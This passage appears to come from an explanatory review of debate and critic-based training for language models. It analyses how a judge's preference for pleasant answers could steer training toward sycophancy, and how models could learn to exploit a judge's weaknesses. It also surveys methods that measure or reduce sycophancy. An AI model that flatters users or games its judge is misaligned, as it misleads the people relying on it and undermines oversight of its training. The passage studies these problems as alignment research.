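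They also tried training Bob to lead the judge to the truth, keeping Alice frozen and using the answer key to reward Bob whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. Bob learned to convince the judge only slowly, although it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well in a separate run that rewarded it for giving the verdict itself. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too stubborn to change its first assessment. If stubbornness was the cause, even an AI judge with nothing at stake can resist a critic who knows the right answer.

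### Weak judges and reluctant judges

These training runs use competition mathematics problems, where judges have no reason to prefer one answer over another. They therefore test judges who cannot easily check an answer, but not judges who would rather the answer were false. This difference matters more in training than in a single verdict.

It is puzzling at first that Wells and colleagues' generator improved while the judge got worse. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on how one attempt scores compared with another. If the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, a correct solution earns on average

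a − b

more than a wrong one. Suppose that harsh critiques lower a from 80% to 30% and b from 30% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

A reluctant judge can make the difference negative. Suppose a café owner accepts the correct answer about the wages 40% of the time and the pleasant answer 60% of the time. The difference is −0.2, so training favours the pleasant answer. If a critique changes these figures to 48% and 52%, the owner judges better, but the difference is still −0.04, and training would still move toward the pleasant answer, only more slowly. If the figures become 52% and 48%, training moves toward the correct answer, although the owner is still wrong almost half the time. The direction of training depends on whether debate makes the judge more likely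 to accept the correct answer than the pleasant one, so two small improvements of the same size can have opposite results.

The critic's incentives would also change. In this protocol, Bob attacks whatever answer Alice gives. An owner who discounts unwelcome evidence would give full weight to an attack on bad news but less to an attack on praise. Alice would then learn that bad news is hard to defend, and Bob would have less success attacking praise, where criticism matters most.

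A model might also easily learn to exploit a judge's taste for pleasant answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem may need its own mathematics. They warn that even a few exploitable problems could therefore teach a model a habit that it applies widely. Approval bias could be such a weakness, since praise that works on a café owner may also work on a novelist.

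Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to give the individual verdicts in future training, while people write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. A café owner's hopes would then have no direct effect on the reward. But the auditors could still prefer a version of the system that gives more agreeable answers. The AI judge might also favour such answers if its developers had trained it on human ratings. Shapira and colleagues show that this kind of training can amplify a small preference for agreement.

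### Training runs that measured sycophancy

None of the debate-training experiments described here measured whether training made the model more or less sycophantic. Kenton and colleagues leave that to future work. Experiments with some other training methods have come closer to measuring it.

Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after training, but their reward came from the Bayesian truth serum instead of debate. Their method did about as well as two methods that require correct answers and better than a third. Among the other peer-prediction rules they tested, one that gives a larger reward for rare answers but doesn't require predictions also reduced sycophancy, while two variants of the truth serum without that extra reward did not. From these results, which cover four rules and one dataset, they conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers produces the effect. This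 could explain why the method helps when most of a model's responses would agree with the user, because a response that disagrees is then rare.

*ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to respond to criticism of its answers to scientific questions. It counts changes from wrong to right as correction and changes from right to wrong as sycophancy, much like the correction and reversal rates used for human judges. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples increased both. At its strongest, it increased sycophancy more than correction, so the model had learned to change its answers but not when to do so. *ReCrit* instead bases the reward on which kind of change the criticism produced. This requires knowing the right answer, which a developer would for a science exam but often not for a café plan.

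*RLAC* (2025) applies training with a critic to tasks without a single correct answer, such as open-ended writing. The critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks whether it does. The result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. For the café, the requirement might be that the monthly costs include every employee's wages. Capital letters or a long speech would not raise the critic's reward, which depends on whether the requirement is met, and the owner would not judge the answer. But the method works only where a reliable validator can check the requirement, and *RLAC* does not test whether people accept the resulting answers.

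Researchers could measure sycophancy in a debate-trained model with the tests that Yang and colleagues used at each stage of ordinary training. The test with objections excludes cases in which an objection leads a model to correct a mistake. The test on personal advice includes a check that presents the same dispute from each person's point of view and counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both people they did nothing wrong.

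A better score after training would still need careful interpretation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* warns that the share of answers a model changes depends on how strongly a user's claim affects it and on how sure it was of its answer. Suppose two models treat a user's objection as 4-to-1 evidence against their answers. A model that was 60% sure of its answer drops to 27% and changes it, while one that was 95% sure drops to 83% and keeps it. The second model looks less sycophantic, although both gave the objection the same weight. Debate training on mathematics could produce such an improvement by making a model surer of its solutions, without making it less inclined to tell a café owner that the plan is sound.
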